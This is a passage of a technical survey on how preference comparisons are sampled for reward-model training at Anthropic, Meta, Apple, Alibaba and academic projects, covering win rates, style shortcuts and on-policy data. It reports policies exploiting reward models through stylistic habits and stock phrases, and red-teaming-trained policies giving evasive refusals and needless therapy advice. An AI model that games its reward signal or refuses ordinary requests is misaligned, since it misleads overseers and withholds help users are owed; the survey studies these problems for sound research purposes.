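The most useful pairs for tracking progress may compare this week's policy with a much older one, but if the new policy nearly always wins, each label gives the reward model little information. The reward model may also learn to reward any harmless habit that distinguishes the new policy, such as an opening phrase it often uses, because responses with that habit keep winning. Same-model pairs don't have this problem. The researchers did not test how the proportion of same-model pairs affected the reward model.

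### Predicted and actual progress

Bai and colleagues used Elo scores from annotators' choices to check the reward model's predictions about the policies trained with it. For a series of snapshots from the final training runs, they converted the average reward into Elo units and compared it with the annotators' scores. The policies improved a good deal by both measures, but by much less according to annotators than the reward model predicted.

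To find out why, the researchers calculated progress in four ways:

1. They took the average reward on a fixed set of held-out prompts, as recorded during training.
2. They took the average reward on the responses from the annotators' actual test conversations.
3. They had the reward model pick a winner for each pair in those conversations and calculated Elo scores from its picks.
4. They calculated Elo scores from the annotators' own picks.

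Much of the discrepancy lay between the first and second measures, which differ only in the conversations the reward model scored. On the held-out prompts, a policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, which was the only kind of situation the policies had trained on. In the live tests, the two competing models had also written every earlier response, and the annotator had reacted to them. The second and third measures gave similar results, so it made little difference whether the researchers used the size of the reward gaps or only their direction. Any difference between the third and fourth measures is disagreement between the reward model and annotators about the same pairs, which is where overoptimisation would show.

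In conversation, each response becomes part of the next prompt, so a change of policy alters both the prompts that the reward model reads and the responses it scores. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI (2023) later tested the two separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They found that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses both reduced a reward model's accuracy, and that responses had the larger effect.

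The reward scale itself may be another cause. If snapshot A beats B by 2 points of reward and B beats C by 2, the formula puts A 4 points above C, which means A should win 98% of comparisons. In practice A may win fewer, because people's preferences need not fit a single scale. Anthropic found something similar when it hired professional writers to play the assistant. Annotators preferred the policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness over the writers' responses 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only policy 51% of the time, even though the helpfulness-only policy did better in direct tests of helpfulness. The researchers attributed this to the writers' prompts, which were unlike annotators' usual conversations.

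The reward model's score is available at every step and takes little compute, but at Anthropic it overestimated progress even with new labels arriving each week. Teams working in rounds therefore have a practical reason to use some of their labels on pairs of responses from different models.

### A comparison with equal amounts of data

Annotators clearly preferred the online policies to one trained on the first two tranches alone. But the online policies also had about 20% more data and improved training settings, so the comparison was not a fair test of weekly collection. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same number, with about 15,000 from each of the three tranches. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings and only helpfulness data.

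Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Neither the amount of data nor the training settings can explain the result, so this is stronger evidence than anything in OpenAI's earlier work that the choice of response sampler matters in itself. It is less clear which property of the mixture helped.

The base data came from one model with one way of sampling. The mixture came from that model, from best-of-n sampling and from a series of trained policies, so it was more recent, more varied and higher in quality. Only a third of it came from the weekly rounds. Another third came from best-of-n sampling, which needs a reward model but no retrained policy, and that third may have produced most of the gain. Training on only the base and best-of-n data would have tested this, and training on responses from only the newest policy would have helped separate the effect of recency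 from that of variety. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) treats variety among the candidate responses as a separate factor. A limited number of samples covers only part of what a model could write, so the labels give an incomplete picture of people's preferences however recent the model is.

Both policies in the experiment were new runs, so neither had written any of the responses its reward model was trained on. The "fresh" online responses came from other policies with the same ancestry and similar training. The result therefore supports on-policy data only in the looser sense, and it doesn't show whether labels on the exact policy's own responses would have been better.

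The annotators also changed over the project. Bai and colleagues thought their workforce had probably improved, which would have given the later tranches better labels whichever model wrote the responses. But they also discouraged repetition, so experienced annotators may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations, which could have had the opposite effect. During the online phase, some annotators could also rewrite a response, and their version then counted as better than the original. Such comparisons made up less than 10% of the online tranche, or at most about 3% of the mixture, but they trained the reward model to prefer human writing.

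The policies also trained on different prompts. Each used prompts from its own set of comparisons, along with others that a language model had generated. Prompts from the later tranches included earlier conversation turns written by better models, so the second policy trained on better conversations as well as with a different reward model.

### Red-teaming data without good answers

The weekly rounds covered only helpfulness. The reward model learned about harmful requests almost entirely from the starting model's responses, and the instructions to annotators made those responses less useful than they might have been.

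Red-teamers chose the more harmful response at each turn, and Anthropic trained the reward model to prefer the other one. The conversation continued from the more harmful response, which helped Anthropic explore how badly its models could behave. But each turn then began from a worse position than the last, and red-teamers often had to choose between two bad responses.

A model asked for help breaking into a house could supply a plan, refuse briefly, or refuse while explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it. If annotators compare only plans and brief refusals, the reward model can learn that refusing is better than helping, but not that a refusal with an explanation is better than a brief one. Bai and colleagues called a model that can give the explanatory kind of refusal a "hostage negotiator", and concluded that their data contained nothing from which a model could learn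 this behavior beyond the first turn of a conversation.

The policies learned to refuse harmful requests, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" is enough for a high harmlessness score and requires only that the model recognise a harmful request. In one run, the policy's score on red-teaming prompts reached the top of the range in the training data, while its score on ordinary requests stayed in the middle. Earlier policies had recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

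Collecting more of the same labels would not have helped. The researchers had tried asking red-teamers to pick the less harmful response, but some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at the same time, and made mistakes. As a temporary measure, Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It advised others to have annotators choose the better response.

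An outside audit found few good answers in the data. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the preferred responses in Anthropic's released red-teaming data. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. The auditors did the labelling themselves and the category boundaries are debatable, but the acceptable share is so small that this matters little. Part of the problem was the model that generated the responses. If a starting model seldom gives a good answer to a harmful request, few pairs will contain one, whatever annotators are told to pick.

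Researchers still use this dataset. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes 54 reward models trained on it to study how helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Anthropic's reward models trained on only one of these goals did far worse than chance on the other. Some of this conflict may come from the instructions given to red-teamers, since a reward model trained on few helpful refusals has few examples from which to learn that the goals are compatible.

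By the end of 2022, Anthropic had changed both the instructions and the source of the labels. In the comparisons for *Constitutional AI*, annotators were told to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness Elo between the helpfulness-only policy and the policy trained for both goals was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The new annotators came from a different supplier, but the researchers attributed the change mainly to the instructions. Elo scores gathered under different instructions are therefore not comparable.

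For training, a language model guided by written principles labelled 182,831 pairs in place of the human red-teamers. Both responses in each pair came from the model that reinforcement learning started from, so the labelled responses resembled the policy's own at first, but less so as the policy changed. Policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-teaming prompts. The researchers proposed returning to repeated rounds, which they had found valuable with human labels, and having the AI labeller automatically label new responses as the policy changed.

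## Llama 2 and Llama 3, with the new model paired against the previous one

Anthropic mixed same-model and cross-model pairs, and used the cross-model ones to rate its snapshots. For Llama 2, a family of language models released in July 2023, Meta normally used cross-model pairs. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose one. Meta took the responses from two different variants of the model and varied the temperature to make them differ as much as possible. It preferred pairs to longer rankings like OpenAI's because annotators could cover a wider range of prompts for the same effort.

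Annotators also graded each choice on a four-point scale: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own instructions. Meta trained one reward model for each goal because Anthropic had found that the two can conflict.

### Fourteen weekly batches

An appendix to *Llama 2* lists 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. The first batch had 5,561, the fifth 49,375, the tenth 136,729 and the last 249,356. The batches grew because Meta brought in more annotators and the experienced ones worked faster. The last four batches supplied 55% of all the comparisons. Meta kept the old comparisons when it trained new reward models, but recent responses had more influence than early ones, without any special weighting, because the later batches were larger. Meta also set aside 1,000 comparisons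 from each batch for testing.

Touvron and colleagues wanted new labels on the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning, because each improved Llama 2-Chat (the version trained for conversation) produced responses unlike those the reward model had been trained on (distribution shift). They did not report a run without this step, so their project shows that the approach is workable but not how much it helped.

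Touvron and colleagues' use of other data suggests that unfamiliar responses do little harm as long as fresh ones are included too. They trained the first reward models on public datasets, which contained responses from people and from other companies' models. They noted that the reward model only had to judge Llama 2-Chat's responses, but they saw no harm from the public data and kept it in the mixture, hoping it would make the reward model harder to exploit.

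Meta collected preference labels in 14 weekly batches and numbered its preference-trained versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Unless annotators also saw unnumbered variants, each version supplied responses for nearly three weeks on average.

Over the 14 batches, annotators rated far more pairs "negligibly better/unsure" and fewer "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues attributed this to better models more often giving two equally good responses. The pairing may also have contributed, because the two models in a pair would have become more alike if each new version improved by less than the one before.

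The reward models did much worse on these close pairs. This table shows how often each one agreed with the annotators on held-out data for its own task:

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

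As at Anthropic, some of this decline reflects disagreement among the annotators themselves.

Meta used the ratings in training too, by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

With a margin of 1 for "significantly better", a reward model that scores the chosen response 1 point higher has the same loss as it would for equal scores without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap. In a test of the helpfulness model, margins from 0 to 1 raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Margins three times as large gave 62.9% and slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can make reinforcement learning unstable.

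### How many labels a comparison needs

After Meta trained a new version, it used both that version and the previous one to write responses for the next batch. Touvron and colleagues wrote that this gave them a model comparison "for free" on new prompts and could make the responses more varied. Thomas Scialom, who was responsible for the Llama 2 annotation budget, told the podcast Latent Space that every prompt got one response from the old model and one from the new, so the team could calculate a win rate automatically.

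Pairing the new model with the previous one was the last of several checks. The Llama 2 team first compared candidate models by their average reward. It also scored them with a second reward model trained on public data, in case the policy had learned to exploit the first. Reward models can also be biased toward responses from their own base model. In an experiment for *RewardBench 2*, they gave such responses slightly higher scores than other reward models did. Two versions of Llama 2-Chat share a base model, so most of that bias should cancel when a reward model compares them, but errors that the policy has learned to exploit would not. Human labels on the two versions can reveal those errors.

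The number of labels required depends on how close the versions are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion, which for a win rate w measured on n independent pairs is

√(w(1 − w)/n).

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of cross-model pairs. A common threshold for ruling out chance is a lead over 50% of two standard errors, which requires n to be 1 divided by the square of the lead. Detecting a win rate of 55% therefore takes 1/0.05² = 400 pairs, and detecting 52% takes 2,500. If the designer instead draws the model for each response at random from the two, half the pairs will come from a single model and can't show which model is better, so the same comparisons take 800 and 5,000 labels.

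These are minimum figures. If the true win rate is exactly 55%, a sample of 400 will show a lead of two standard errors only about half the time. Doubling the number of cross-model pairs raises that chance to about 80%.

Labels from the same dialogue depend on each other, as they did in Anthropic's ratings, and this raises the figures further. Miller found that allowing for related questions more than tripled the standard error on one reading test. Meta's dialogues averaged 3.9 turns. In the worst case, all the labels in a dialogue agree and each dialogue counts as a single observation, so the 400 pairs become about 1,560 and the 2,500 become about 9,750. Having each annotator label many dialogues adds more dependence.

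Meta's large batches made this much less of a problem. If every pair compared the new version with the previous one, two standard errors came to about 1.3 percentage points in the first batch and 0.2 points in the last, before any allowance for related labels. By the last batch, 2,500 pairs were 1% of a week's labels, so Meta could have measured a 52% win rate with a small fraction of its data and chosen the other pairs solely to improve the reward model. A team with a few thousand labels a week has much less freedom to divide its data this way.

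The money saved was also modest. In *Llama 2*, an Interconnects newsletter article from the time of the release, Lambert estimated the market cost of the preference data at more than $8 million in one place and about $25 million in another. That is roughly $6 to $18 per comparison, so 2,500 separate evaluation labels would have cost between $14,000 and $44,000. The larger benefit was probably speed, because the team did not have to organise a separate evaluation. For its published comparisons with other companies' models, Meta used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, or some 12,000 judgements per comparison.

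The varied temperatures make the win rate harder to interpret, because it averages over several settings and users will normally use the model at only one. Preference training also changes how a model responds to temperature. When Meta drew between 10 and 100 samples from a preference-trained Llama 2-Chat and kept the best, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best, and the team had to readjust the setting as the model changed. The same temperature may therefore suit one version better than the other. Miller advises against changing the temperature to get more stable results, unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. One solution is to calculate the win rate only from pairs where both models used the temperature planned for release.

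An overall win rate can also hide the loss of a narrow skill. Suppose the new version wins 60% of comparisons overall, 1% of prompts ask for rhyming verse, and a fault cuts its win rate on those prompts from 60% to 30%. The overall win rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. But 2,500 cross-model pairs would contain about 25 requests for verse, just enough to separate 30% from 50% at two standard errors. A team that records the type of each prompt can find such a fault with the labels it already has.

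### When the reward model can learn style instead of quality

Besides measuring progress, cross-model pairs give the reward model direct evidence of how far the new model's responses should score above the old model's. If annotators compare old responses only with old ones, and new only with new, the reward model has to infer this difference from features that both groups share.

An experiment in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) supports the general idea. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same data. Accuracy depended on the size of the learned reward gaps and on how well the training comparisons connected to the test responses. The datasets differed in subject matter and in which models wrote the responses, so the result does not show how well comparisons need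 to connect successive versions of one model.

But if the new version nearly always wins, the reward model may learn to reward one of the new version's habits, such as opening with "Certainly!". Anthropic's cross-model pairs carried the same risk.

Take the extreme case of a reward model that ignores content and gives a fixed bonus to anything in the new version's style. The bonus that best fits the labels is log(w/(1 − w)), where w is the new version's win rate. The table compares this with the number of pairs a team needs to establish that the new version is better:

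| New version's win rate | Cross-model pairs needed | Best-fitting style bonus | Training loss removed by style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 55% | 400 | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| 75% | 16 | 1.10 | 19% |
| 90% | fewer than 10 | 2.20 | 53% |

Recognising the new version's style barely reduces the reward model's loss when the two versions are close in quality, so the model has to learn from the content. If the new version wins 90% of the time, recognising its style removes more than half the loss. A team also needs fewer pairs to tell which version is better when the gap is large, so after a large improvement it can draw both responses from the same model in most pairs and still measure its progress. Choosing the model for each response at random produces some of these same-model pairs automatically, although it looks wasteful for evaluation.

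A style bonus is harmless if every response from the policy gets it equally, because the reward gaps between them don't change. It becomes a problem when the policy can use the style more often. For example, a policy that opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly!" can raise its average score by opening all of them that way.

A trained classifier can easily tell models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to identify which of five chat models from different companies wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice, and shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy. For a group of four smaller models, asking for responses of at most 100 words in a single paragraph lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

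Successive versions of one model should be harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguished between different-sized Qwen2.5 models with 63% to 86% accuracy, depending on the pair, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 96.8% for a pretrained Qwen model and its instruction-trained version. For models from two rounds of preference training, it could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how much each round changes the model. The classifier did little better than chance at separating responses that one model wrote with different sampling methods. This is a reason to vary the temperature within one model, which makes responses more varied but gives the reward model few clues to their source.

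Sun and colleagues showed that these clues exist, but not that reward models use them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, provide more direct evidence of harm, in a more extreme setting. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation on pairs about safety. In one version of the data, the chosen response always came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model in training. The loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. After training, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 54% of prompts designed to elicit them. When both responses came from the model in training and a reward model picked the better one, the average was 14%. Scores on general tasks hardly changed.

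Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned superficial differences instead of safety, but they could not identify those differences. In a related dataset, which paired human-chosen responses with a model's own, there was no clear improvement from matching the average length, removing formatting marks or matching relevance to the prompt.

The comparison with Meta's method is loose because nobody judged the GPT-4o pairs individually. The stronger model's response was always marked as preferred, even if it was no safer. When the researchers pooled responses from 11 models and had a reward model pick the best and worst, the average fell to 22%. Judging responses individually therefore seems to remove most of the harm, though the pool also differed in which models wrote the rejected responses. Meta's annotators judged every pair, and both of its models belonged to one family, so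 the danger for Llama 2 was real but probably much smaller.

Meta's standard accuracy test could have missed the problem. The held-out examples came from the same batches as the training data, so they presumably contained the same pairings, and a reward model that relied on style would have done well on them too. A better check is to measure accuracy separately on the pairs that the older version won, because a reward model that only recognised the newer style would get all of these wrong.

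The pairs also differed from the responses the reward model was later used to judge. In its main training method, Meta used the reward model to pick the best of many responses to a prompt, all from the most recent model. If Scialom's account holds for every prompt, the reward model had never trained on a comparison of two responses from the same model, except in the public data. The preferences people showed between different models' responses should mostly carry over, but two responses from one model tend to be more alike, and the table of accuracies shows that the reward models did poorly on close pairs.

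Researchers have also tried to correct for style during training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) covers a broad group of shortcuts, including length, tone and flattery. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) alters responses without changing their meaning, checks whether the reward model's preference shifts or flips, and gives less weight in training to the pairs where it does. This needs no extra labels. A team that controls its own response sampler can also avoid some of the problem by adding pairs in which both responses come from the same model.

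### The version that lost its rhymes

Meta found a regression between versions, but Touvron and colleagues attributed it to the samples used for fine-tuning, not to which pairs annotators compared. Up to RLHF-V4, the team trained the next version to imitate responses chosen by best-of-n sampling from the latest model, a step that didn't involve annotators.

At first, Meta trained each new version of Llama 2 only on responses selected from the previous version, so RLHF-V3 trained on samples from RLHF-V2 and none from RLHF-V1. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which the team noticed by reading its responses.

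Each new version started again from the base model, so V3 could recover V2's abilities only from V2's best samples. If few of those samples rhymed well, V3 had little to learn from, and the next version would have had even less. Touvron and colleagues described the loss as forgetting and called for more research into its causes.

From then on, they added the best samples from all earlier versions. They reported that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but gave no figures. Other things also changed between versions, including the reward model and the number of prompts, so the older samples may not account for all of the improvement.

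The episode shows that the latest model's output can be too narrow to be the only source of training examples, even when that model is the best overall. It isn't evidence for showing annotators responses from older models. It also provides little evidence about which preference labels to keep, because Meta had never discarded the old ones.

### More models and edited responses for Llama 3

Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, whose largest model had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta made several models available to annotators after each round and took the two responses to each prompt from different models. The models could differ in their training data and methods, which added variety and let some specialise.

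Meta made one of the models an expert in programming by continuing the pretraining of a partly trained Llama 3 on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), more than 85% of them code, then giving it separate preference training. Annotators used it to produce better code comparisons in later rounds. Its responses were on-policy for the main model only in the looser sense, but on a hard programming task, comparing two good answers may be more useful than comparing two failures from the main model.

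The "free" comparison needs more labels when there are more models. Four models form six pairings, so collecting 2,500 labels for each pairing takes 15,000 labels, compared with 2,500 for two models. The Elo method that Anthropic used can reduce this number by combining results across pairings. But a code expert may beat a general model on programming and lose to it on everything else, and a single rating would then depend mainly on the mix of prompts. For Llama 3, 82% of comparisons were on general English prompts and only 7% on code. Scialom's description of one old and one new model for every prompt may fit only part of this data.

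Annotators could also improve the response they had chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Scialom told Latent Space that the step was for cases, such as code, where both responses were very bad. Anthropic's red-teaming data had lacked good answers for a similar reason, and here the edited responses supplied them.

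The edited response and the original usually share most of their text, so they differ mainly in what the annotator changed. That makes the pair informative, but a version of the style problem remains. Because the edited response always ranks first, the reward model can learn to favour signs of human editing whether or not an edit helped. Edits that the model makes itself, in response to feedback, should leave fewer such signs.

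Meta trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs in which annotators had rated one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other, and discarded pairs with similar responses. It also dropped the margin term from the reward model's loss because the term helped less as the amount of data grew.

A team that filters its training data this way should still calculate win rates from all the labels. If half the pairs are close and the new model wins 50% of those and 80% of the rest, its overall win rate is 65%, but counting only the pairs kept for training would give 80%. The discarded labels are useful only for evaluation, so if close pairs become more common from round to round, as they did for Llama 2, a larger part of the annotation budget goes to labels that aren't used for training.

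The reward model and the policy used labels from different rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the rule: the reward model trained on all the preference data available at the time, and the policy mainly on the latest batches, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. Meta trained the policy with direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]),

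where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β was 0.1. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

Old comparisons are more useful for training a reward model than for direct preference optimisation. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, so comparisons of old responses can still teach it that a correct answer beats an incorrect one. Direct preference optimisation changes the probabilities of the responses in the pair. If both came from a much older model, training mostly adjusts the probability of text that the current policy would seldom write, and corrects few of the mistakes it now makes. Meta briefly gave the same reason, writing that recent data better matched the policy in training. It did not report results for training the policy on all the rounds, or the reward model on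 only the recent ones.

Even the latest batches were not strictly on-policy, because models from earlier rounds had generated the responses. In each round, Meta started again from a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on selected responses, and then trained it on the preference labels. The samples for fine-tuning usually came from the best model of the previous round, but Meta could use another model for a capability at which that model did better. A team that does this needs win rates for each kind of prompt to know which model to use.

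## Apple's model committee and other mixed pools of models

For Llama 3, Meta had annotators compare responses from several models that differed in training data and method. Apple made such a mixture its standard procedure. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes how Apple trained a model of about 3 billion parameters to run on its devices and a larger one to run on servers. Apple wrote that one of the most important lessons was to collect each new batch of human comparisons using "a diverse set of the best performing models".

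### How the committee works

Apple calls this set of models the committee and renews it for every batch of labels:

1. Apple gathers the most promising recent models from each of its training methods, along with the best models from earlier rounds.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses sampled from the committee. They mark how much better the preferred response is on a four-step scale, and grade each response separately for following instructions, length, truthfulness and harmlessness.
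3. Apple updates the reward model with the new labels.
4. It trains a new set of models, using all of its methods.
5. It forms the next committee and collects the next batch.

The committee includes models trained in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good responses, and rejection sampling teaches it to imitate the responses the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning also use bad responses, which the model learns to avoid. Apple found, without giving figures, that the methods that use bad responses improved reasoning skills such as mathematics more, while rejection sampling was better for writing and following instructions.

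If Apple is right, mixing models trained by different methods has a benefit that mixing snapshots from a single training run does not. Suppose a user asks for a clear explanation of a calculation. A model trained by reinforcement learning may get the numbers right but explain them badly, while one trained by rejection sampling may do the reverse. Each response then has a large advantage over the other, and the two advantages roughly cancel. In the linear reward model described earlier, this is the most informative kind of pair. If the user asked only for the answer, the better reasoner would win and the pair would be less informative.

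Apple also uses the committee to produce training responses for new models. It samples several responses to each prompt from every member, and the latest reward model picks the best one for the new models to imitate. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 80% of mathematics prompts and model B to 80% of writing prompts, with equal numbers of each. A team that trained on only one model's responses would get the better answer half the time, whichever model it chose. If it used both models and a reward model that picks correctly for 75% of prompts, it would get the better answer 75% of the time. The reward model has to compare responses from different models, and the committee's cross-model pairs train it to do this. Apple trained its final on-device model on more than a million responses selected this way.

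Apple's reward model loss also suits a mixed pool, although Apple does not give this as the reason for it. The standard loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses widens. Apple instead set a target probability p for each grade of preference:

loss = −p log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)).

This loss is lowest when the reward gap equals log(p/(1 − p)). The targets were 0.95 for "significantly better" (a gap of 2.9), 0.85 for "better" (1.7), 0.75 for "slightly better" (1.1) and 0.65 for "negligibly better" (0.6). If one committee member wins every comparison but is only rated "slightly better", the reward model can keep increasing its bonus for that member's style under the standard loss, whereas the best bonus under Apple's loss is 1.1. Apple reported that this worked better than the margin Meta used for Llama 2, but again gave no figures.

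Apple has not published enough to show how much the committee itself helped. It published controlled tests of some pretraining choices, but its technical appendix on RLHF covers only the reward model's loss and the reinforcement learning algorithm. Apple did not compare a reward model trained on committee responses with one trained on the same number of responses from the newest model. It also did not report the committee's size or how it paired the responses.

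These details affect how often annotators see responses from the newest model. If a committee has five members and each response comes from a member picked at random, the newest model appears in 36% of pairs and produces both responses in 4%. A larger committee adds variety but lowers both percentages.

### Apple's changes in 2025

A year later, Apple (2025) described its post-training without mentioning a committee, so it is unclear whether Apple still used one. It now trained both the on-device and server models with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. The reward model still learned from pairs and from grades of single responses, but its data now included prompts with images.

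For mathematics and for scientific questions about images, a program checked the final answer and supplied the reward. This removes part of the case for a committee, because the reward model no longer needs examples from a strong mathematical reasoner to learn to recognise correct answers.

Apple also put more work into choosing prompts. Its graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data it sampled, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple trained a separate reward model to find prompts on which preferences matched the graders' ratings of overall helpfulness, and used these prompts for reinforcement learning. Compared with the previous text prompts, the new set raised scores on five automatic benchmarks by 4% to 10% and human satisfaction by 1.3% to 2.0%. This gain is better documented than any benefit of the committee, but it comes from choosing the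 prompts the policy trains on, not the models that write the responses annotators compare.

### Responses from one model family

A committee like Apple's mixes differently trained versions of a model. Some developers also mix models of different sizes from their own model family, and others use models from many makers.

According to *Baichuan 2* (2023), the Chinese company Baichuan trained its reward model only on responses from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and from different stages of training. It also tried responses from other companies' models and from public datasets, but these did not improve the reward model's accuracy. Baichuan gave no figures for this test and did not say how many outside responses it had tried.

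Meta had made a similar observation for Llama 2 but kept its public data because it might help prevent exploitation of the reward model. Both choices fit the evidence, because a reward model's accuracy on a test is weak evidence of what happens once training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

Alibaba's Qwen models provide more detail. For the first of them, *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), developers sampled responses from Qwen models of different sizes, with different sampling strategies. They expected varied responses to be easier for annotators to compare and to produce a better reward model. The reward model trained in two stages, first on a very large collection of comparisons and then on a smaller, more carefully labelled set of Qwen responses. The table shows how often it agreed with the labels in several test sets after each stage:

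| Test set | After first stage | After training on Qwen responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen responses, before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen responses, after RLHF | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI PRM800K (mathematics) | 70.6% | 70.5% |

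The second stage improved accuracy by 12 and 8 points on Qwen's own responses and by almost nothing elsewhere. This fits the case for labelling a model family's own responses, but the Qwen test sets also shared annotation guidelines, and probably annotators and kinds of prompt, with the training data. The reward model may have learned the preferences of Alibaba's annotators more than how Qwen models write. Labels from the same annotators on another company's responses would have separated these two effects.

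By the following year, Alibaba's procedure resembled Apple's. Alibaba trained the reward model in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) on responses from Qwen models at various stages of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, sampled at different temperatures. People labelled some pairs and automatic methods labelled others. Alibaba also added the roughly 150,000 pairs it had used for direct preference optimisation, in which one response had passed a quality check and the other had failed. Like Apple, it did not test its mixture against a simpler one, so neither company has published evidence that this design works better.

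### Pools from many makers

Academic datasets often use a wider mix of models. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 17 models that included GPT-4, Google's Bard, several versions of Llama and smaller open models. They picked four models at random for each of 63,967 prompts. To vary the responses further, they gave each model a written principle to follow, such as a reminder to be truthful. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Later pools have grown larger, with *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) using 30 models from 12 families.

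When a pool includes models from different makers, the reward model can learn to recognise a maker's style instead of judging quality. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including strong and weak models from the same series. Llama 2's chat models came in three sizes, so responses with a similar style could be good or poor. If a style wins half its comparisons, scoring it higher doesn't improve the reward model's predictions. This works less well for Bard, because the pool had no weaker model from the same series. GPT-4 also both wrote responses and judged them, and language models tend to favour their own writing.

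The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with people's choices 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets. The best earlier open reward model with results on all four averaged 60.1%. This suggests that a reward model trained on labels from a wide pool of models can also judge responses from outside that pool, though the new reward model was also larger, with 13 billion parameters compared with 7 billion. Adding human-labelled public data raised the average to 71.0%. On the one test set that had no counterpart in the added data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

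The Allen Institute for AI adapted this method for *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1, and tested how much it helped to include the policy's own responses. The researchers used the same prompts to make three sets of pairs:

- In the off-policy set, other models wrote both responses.
- In the on-policy set, the starting policy wrote one response and another model wrote the other.
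- The combined set drew on both, so that each model contributed a similar number of responses.

The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on each set with direct preference optimisation, and its average performance was better with the set that included the policy's responses than with the off-policy set. The pairs called on-policy still contained responses from two different models, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the policy wrote both.

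The final training data was still mostly off-policy. For one group of prompts, it contained 19,444 on-policy pairs and 96,911 off-policy pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs in all. The researchers also expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing its existing responses in more ways, but average performance stayed about the same.

A wide pool can also become outdated. The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspected that most of the models in UltraFeedback's pool were weaker than the larger model even before its preference training. A policy may learn little from comparisons between two responses that are both worse than its own.

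### When outside responses help the policy

Later experiments differ on whether a policy learns more from its own responses than from another model's. *CroCo* (2026) describes preference training for two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. When each model learned from its own responses, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings and aya in 11. When EuroLLM learned from aya's responses instead, with everything else unchanged, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. Aya's responses had worked well for aya, so they were not simply poor training data. But aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, and responses from a stronger outside model might have worked better.

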